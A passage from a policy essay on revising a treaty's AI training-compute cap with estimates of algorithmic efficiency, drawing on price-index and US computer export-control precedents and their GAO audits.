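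Reference runs leave less room for this. The body can publish the run sizes, tuning budgets and scoring rules years ahead and keep only the test questions and target levels secret. A rival could then train models with the reference recipe and one public new recipe on its own chips for about $4 million, if the treaty exempted those runs too. Two runs never match exactly because they start from different random values, so the parties would also have to agree on how much the results may differ.

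The body could test stability by having two teams estimate E without consulting each other, and count the result only if they agree within a factor of two. If each team is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, they will agree about 77% of the time. Two teams as uncertain as Anson Ho was about his guess of 10x a year would agree only 30% of the time. Agreement doesn't prove the teams are right, since both could be unaware of a secret recipe.

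Checking the body's past estimates against the values it later settles on takes years. Suppose the body publishes an 80% range with every estimate, but its ranges are too narrow and contain the later value only half the time. Over 12 independent reviews, it would have about an 81% chance of being right seven times or fewer, compared with 7% for a body with accurate ranges. Twelve reviews would therefore usually expose the problem, but they take three years if held quarterly and 12 years if held annually.

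### A review in ninety days

The table shows a possible review based on reference runs. The training time assumes five new recipes, an E of about 9 and 1,000 H100 chips. Each recipe's ladder of runs takes about five days on those chips. The other times are assumptions and are optimistic for an international organisation.

| Step | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers answer the data request and submit recipes | 14 | 14 |
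| The body checks the filings and chooses five recipes | 10 | 24 |
| The body trains the recipes at increasing sizes | 25 | 49 |
| It applies post-training and runs the sealed tests | 10 | 59 |
| A second team repeats the decisive result | 7 | 66 |
| Governments examine the record and object | 14 | 80 |
| The Executive Council decides | 10 | 90 |

The estimate describes the methods developers had at the filing deadline, so the evidence is 76 days old when a new cap takes effect, and it keeps ageing until the next decision. The table below compares yearly and quarterly cycles, assuming developers disclose everything and the body doesn't project its estimate forward.

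| | Yearly review | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the evidence just before the next decision | 441 days | 167 days |
| Error in the cap by then, at 3x a year | 3.8x too high | 1.7x |
| At 10x a year | 16x | 2.9x |
| At 60x a year | 140x | 6.5x |

If the parties want to keep the cap within a factor of two, a yearly review is too slow even at 3x a year, and a quarterly one is fast enough at 3x but not at 10x. If the body started a review every month, with three in progress at once, the error at 10x a year would stay just below 2x. The training step takes 25 days, so a single cluster could just about handle a new review each month.

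Heim and Koessler recommend that officials examine a compute threshold at least every couple of months, and more often if progress speeds up. A fixed timetable would also make reviews more likely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

According to the same article, Congress can save time by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. If the treaty allowed this for cuts to the cap, a lower cap could apply on day 66, once the second team had confirmed the result, while governments examined the record. With quarterly reviews, the largest error at 10x a year would fall from 2.9x to 2.5x.

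A ninety-day review is too slow for the thirty-day emergency cuts in MIRI's draft, but an emergency review could test only the recipe that caused the alarm. The Council would have the result on day 25 if it took five days to obtain the recipe, five to train a model with it, ten for post-training and tests, and five for a second team.

### Why a biased price index still binds

Price indices show that a number can bind people even when experts know it is wrong. The US consumer price index determines the yearly increase in Social Security pensions and the payments due under many private contracts. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists appointed by the Senate Finance Committee, concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, more than a third of measured inflation, which was then around 3%. The commission attributed over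 half of the bias to new and improved products, and much of the rest to shoppers switching to cheaper goods.

At that rate, a pension tied to the index would be about 12% too high after ten years. Congress still kept the link. The alternative was to set pension increases by vote, as it had before 1975, and any correction would have taken money from pensioners. The bias was also small and steady enough for people to allow for it. An employer who knows that the index rises a point too fast each year can offer a lower basic wage.

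How the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the index probably matters too. The bureau releases the figure every month on a date announced in advance, makes its method public, and almost never revises the main index, so both sides of a contract know what they owe. When the bureau improved its formula in 1999, it applied the change only to future figures, so past payments were unaffected.

A technical body could copy the fixed dates and public method, but it can't count on its errors being small and steady. An error of 1.1% a year would take 63 years to put a limit off by a factor of two. If the body assumes that efficiency grows 3x a year and the true rate is 10x, the cap will be off by that much in seven months. Developers also hold much of the evidence about E and could distort the estimate, whereas pensioners have little influence over the prices used to adjust their pensions. Overpaying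 a pension costs money, but setting a cap too high may allow a model that nobody can withdraw.

### How the United States revised its computer thresholds

American export controls are a closer precedent, because they set a numerical limit on computing that had to keep up with technology. Exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, and the government measured that power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the licensing threshold as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. The table gives the main later changes for China, Russia and similar countries.

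| Announced | New threshold | In force |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military users) | January 1996 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military users) | By February 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | October 2000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | January 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | March 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | April 2006 |

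From 1992 to 2002 the threshold roughly doubled every year. Had the 1996 rule stayed in place, many new desktop computers would have needed a licence by 2004, when most ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

Legal procedure sometimes lagged behind the technology. Exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a notification level, which was set below the licensing threshold. Under a 1997 law, a change to this level could take effect only six months after the president had justified it to Congress. The Clinton administration announced a level of 28,000 MTOPS on 3 August 2000, but it did not take effect until 26 February 2001, and a level of 85,000 replaced it 22 days later (White House, 2006). The second change was faster because Congress had cut the waiting period to 60 days.

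Replacing the unit of measurement took far longer. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 Clinton said there was no meaningful standard, but he kept the controls because the law required them. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate such controls, adopted weighted teraflops, which count high-precision additions and multiplications and give extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers. The US Department of Commerce's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) dates the American switch to 24 April 2006, more than ten years after the study.

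### What the auditors found

The law required the president to explain each increase, and Congress's audit office, the GAO, to check the explanation. To justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the administration predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the president's report had named as suppliers and found that only Unisys was making such a machine by May (*Export Controls*, 2002).

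Officials had relied on what the computer industry told them. Commerce officials said the department hadn't formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. The president's report also contained little about what a foreign army could do with the newly unrestricted machines, although computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told the auditors that the threshold was based on the market and what the government thought it could control.

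The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that controls no longer worked because buyers could link many small computers together. GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found such clusters didn't match a single powerful machine.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) made similar complaints four years later. The auditors couldn't determine why the government had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops over the other values it had considered. Agencies had collected a lot of data but hadn't recorded how they got from the data to the decision. They had also relied on a public list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, whose owners report their own figures. Commerce defended the list as reliable and said that the Defense Department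 had compared it with its own tests, but nobody could show the auditors how many machines had been compared.

Changing the unit also hid a large relaxation of the controls. Since 2002 the government had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and 28 of them needed no licence under the new threshold. A technical body that changes its benchmarks or reference recipe should therefore publish the cap under both the old and the new method, so that governments can see whether the switch has moved the limit.

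The export thresholds changed often enough, but the changes didn't follow a fixed method or give a repeatable result. Audits didn't correct this, because the GAO could only recommend changes. By 2006 the government had carried out one of three recommendations from earlier audits. The parties to a treaty could attach a consequence, such as barring any increase in the cap until the body has published a record that outsiders can follow. Missing documents shouldn't block a cut, because a government could then keep the cap high by withholding them.

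The parties also need to say what the limit is meant to prevent. GAO's *Export Controls*, an earlier audit that covered the July 1999 changes, found that the government had never clearly stated which security interests the computer thresholds protected. The threshold could then drift towards whatever was easy to control. A training cap could drift the same way, because a low estimate of E would justify a cap that inspectors find easier to enforce. Stored reference models would make this drift easier to notice, since they show the capability the parties originally agreed to allow.

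### Objections to effective compute as a legal measure

Heim and Koessler would keep legal thresholds in plain training compute and have agencies adjust them as needed. They consider effective compute hard to measure, and they worry that because it combines compute with capabilities, it could look like a complete measure of risk and regulators might neglect other checks. They also noted in 2024 that few researchers had studied algorithmic efficiency. Many more estimates have appeared since, but they differ so much that effective compute is still hard to measure.

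Their comparison of possible metrics is more favourable to effective compute than this advice suggests. They rate it above training compute for how closely it follows risk, and they expect it to need less frequent updates. It does worse on ease of measurement, outside verification and resistance to evasion. They call it highly promising as a subject for research.

Regularly reviewing a plain threshold still requires an estimate of E. If an agency lowers a threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP solely because algorithms have improved, it has assumed an E of 5, whether or not it publishes that figure. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and then review it periodically. Those reviews would also require some estimate of E. Leaving the estimate unstated gives an agency useful flexibility when a threshold only triggers scrutiny, but under a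 ban between rivals it would invite the kind of dispute that the GAO had with the Commerce Department.

Sara Hooker raises a more basic objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she questions whether training compute is a good guide to risk. Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold is only a first filter, but that defence doesn't apply to MIRI's cap, which is a ban.

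Converting the cap to effective compute answers only part of Hooker's objection, because two models with the same effective compute needn't be equally dangerous. Specialised biological models, for instance, generally take about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers used to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, including known chemical agents. A cap low enough to stop such tools would also stop much harmless work, so governments would need separate rules for them.

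Even among general-purpose models, risk may not rise smoothly with effective compute. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring answers as either right or wrong. But where a task requires a fully correct result, a twofold error in E could matter little at one level of the cap and a lot at another.

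If compute is a poor guide to the danger the parties fear, that is as much a problem for a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP as for a cap revised using estimates of E, and the fixed cap also weakens every year. Hooker's objection is a reason to set the original ceiling cautiously and to keep testing models trained below it.

### Letting the estimate set only a bound

The parties could also give the estimate less authority. At a minimum, they could use it only to decide whether the cap should rise or fall, and leave governments to negotiate the amount. Nearly everyone who has measured training efficiency finds that it is improving, so there would rarely be doubt that the cap should fall. But the United States or China could veto anything more than a token cut.

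A bound would restrict them more. If a sealed run shows that E is at least 5, any cap above 2 × 10^23 FLOP would allow more capability than the parties agreed to. The treaty could make this ceiling take effect automatically. Governments would only have to agree on whether the recipe reached the target, not on a growth rate or a forecast. Later discoveries could lower the ceiling further, and it would rise only if someone found a fault in the test.

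Benchmark estimates are too unstable to set the cap, but they could help set a floor for it. If the plausible values of E run up to 50, the treaty could stop the Council from cutting the cap below 2 × 10^22 FLOP without new evidence. This would protect developers from a cut based on one bad data point. Governments would decide how much to allow for private progress between the floor and the ceiling.

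An automatic ceiling would also weaken the veto. Suppose the true value of E is 10, so the right cap is 10^23 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, if one government vetoes every cut, the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, ten times the right level. With the ceiling, the same veto leaves the cap at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the right level. The ceiling would still not account for the gain from any recipe that a government kept out of the sealed runs.
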